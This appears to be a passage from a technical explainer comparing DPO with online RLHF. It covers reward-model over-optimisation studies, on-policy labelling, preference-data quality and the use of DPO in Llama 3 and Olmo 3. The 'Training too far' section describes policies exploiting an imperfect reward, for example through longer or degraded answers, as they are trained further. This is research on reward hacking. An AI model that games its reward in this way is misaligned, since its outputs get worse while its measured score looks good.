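### Is a judge easier to learn than a writer?

The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the network can represent the best policy, and each stage of training finds its exact optimum. This holds however few preference pairs there are, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in real training.

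One proposed explanation is that recognising a good answer is often simpler than writing one. An explicit reward model scores only the finished summary, while fitting DPO's token log-ratios also requires learning how promising every unfinished summary is. If neural networks tend to find simple functions first, a limited dataset may be enough to learn the reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

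Several results fit this account. Explicit reward models were more accurate on held-out pairs than implicit ones built from the same network. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that grading summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the win rate, so the benefit did not come merely from more training examples.

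Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. They tested this with two-word summaries, where online training added only about 1 point. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's. A grader would have to know the human summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in the ROUGE-L test.

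The results of both tests could have other explanations. Two-word answers also leave little room for length bias or for errors that build up over many tokens. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model never saw the human summary of a new post, so its labels were probably poor, which would remove the benefit of online training whatever its cause. The Hamiltonian-cycle test is a partial counterexample, since the implicit reward ranked routes as accurately as the explicit one on a task where checking an answer is far easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues claim only that, of the explanations they considered, they found the least evidence against this one.

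### Training too far

Optimising a policy too far against any imperfect reward can lower the true quality of its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect, called over-optimisation, for explicit reward models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. DPO is also subject to over-optimisation, although it has no separate reward model.

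Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its win rate against the dataset's summaries rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data.

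They fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for explicit reward models:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data, and the curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. If $a$ is three times $b$, the peak is at $d \approx 7.4$, which is a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain, though the rise and fall are clear.

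The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model was less affected. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO. A length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation, so longer answers are only one way for a policy to exploit the implicit reward. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the reward accuracy was clearly related to the win rate. An engineer therefore cannot use either measure to decide when to stop training, and has to sample answers and have them judged.

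Falling likelihood was also a poor warning sign. Win rates at first improved while the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only later. This supports the view that some displacement is part of successful training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the loss not constraining the probability of answers outside the training data. In a toy version, they trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a branching tree. All three losses they tested moved substantial probability to other paths.

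An explicit reward model can also overrate answers missing from the data, but RLHF adds a KL penalty that applies to every answer the policy generates. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO and the explicit reward model both overrated some missing answers. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers improbable because of the KL penalty. The penalty cannot fully explain the online advantage, though. Swamy and colleagues note that adding such a penalty to DPO does not completely close the gap, and they found a gap even when the online and offline versions used the same regularisation.

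Over-optimisation can also happen after training. In the beam-search test, five beams raised the win rate, but more beams produced longer, worse summaries. GPT-4 usually favours longer summaries, so these must have been bad enough to outweigh that bias. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest generating candidates with a different model and using the DPO model only to rank them, which would keep the search away from text whose implicit reward is too high.

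### Why on-policy data narrows the gap

Labelling the model's own answers corrects some of the errors that training on a fixed dataset misses. Suppose DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair and the probability of an unlabelled bad answer rises as a result. The offline loss does not register this rise. In online training, the model soon starts to write the bad answer, the reward model gives it a low score, and the next round of DPO lowers its probability. The labels therefore cover the answers where an error would do most harm, provided the reward model can recognise them as bad. Explicit reward models often generalise better to unfamiliar answers, which makes them suitable for labelling these.

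Xu and colleagues' safety experiment shows the effect in stages. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. In the iterative runs, the model wrote new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest DPO model became the reference policy for the next round. The scores below come from separate evaluation models, and helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a published model.

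| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning first on answers from the dataset brought the reference policy closer to the preference data and raised safety by 16 points. Replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own raised safety further, to PPO's level, but helpfulness remained below PPO's. DPO also reached 95.8% safety on the original dataset after Xu and colleagues removed the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, although helpfulness was again low, at −2.86.

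On-policy answers are not safe in themselves, since in the refusal experiment a model trained on pairs of its own answers refused fewer harmful requests. Nor does a new sample help unless its label carries information. Consider a method that always treats an expert's answer as preferred and the model's own latest answer as rejected. With a linear loss, pushing down the model's own samples has no effect on average, because

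$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Swamy and colleagues use this identity to prove that, on average, such training is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified online DPO. In both cases the sampled answers add nothing, because no judge has chosen between them.

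### Better answers or better labels?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the preferred answers has the greatest effect on the result. The argument starts from the reward $\log \pi_w/\pi_l$ described earlier, which compares the sources of the preferred and rejected answers. Its optimal policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

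If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO can at best reproduce the preferred answers. Changing the rejected answers often matters less, because if two sets differ only in kinds of text that rarely appear among the preferred answers, the policy avoids such text either way.

The experimental results were consistent with this. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently produced better models, whereas changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Improving the preferred answers also helped when the quality gap within each pair stayed the same.

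At the values of $\beta$ that engineers often use, however, the optimal policy's answers can be better than the preferred answers, because a small $\beta$ amplifies any difference between the sources of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, the rejected answers come from that policy, and 75% of the preferred answers are good. The odds of being good are then 3 times higher for preferred answers than for rejected ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, and the optimal policy writes a good answer more than 99.99% of the time.

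Tang and colleagues also found that pairs of answers from their strongest policy made poor offline training data, even though the answers were excellent. Pairing that policy's answers with those of an earlier, weaker version did not help much either. Data worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A model may learn little from an excellent answer if it would hardly ever write anything similar.

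Ivison and colleagues compared subsets of UltraFeedback and found that careful labelling mattered more than having strong models write the answers. The best labels came from rating each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and then averaging the ratings. The studies changed different things, so they don't show whether answers or labels matter more. But each shows that the choice of preference pairs can matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

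### DPO in open models

Developers of open models often combine DPO with an explicit reward or with reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model, used it to select sampled answers for fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. It repeated this process over several rounds with newer preference data. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI uses DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code. DPO is useful as a middle stage because it takes little compute, and reinforcement learning can then be used for the skills where it has had its clearest advantage.
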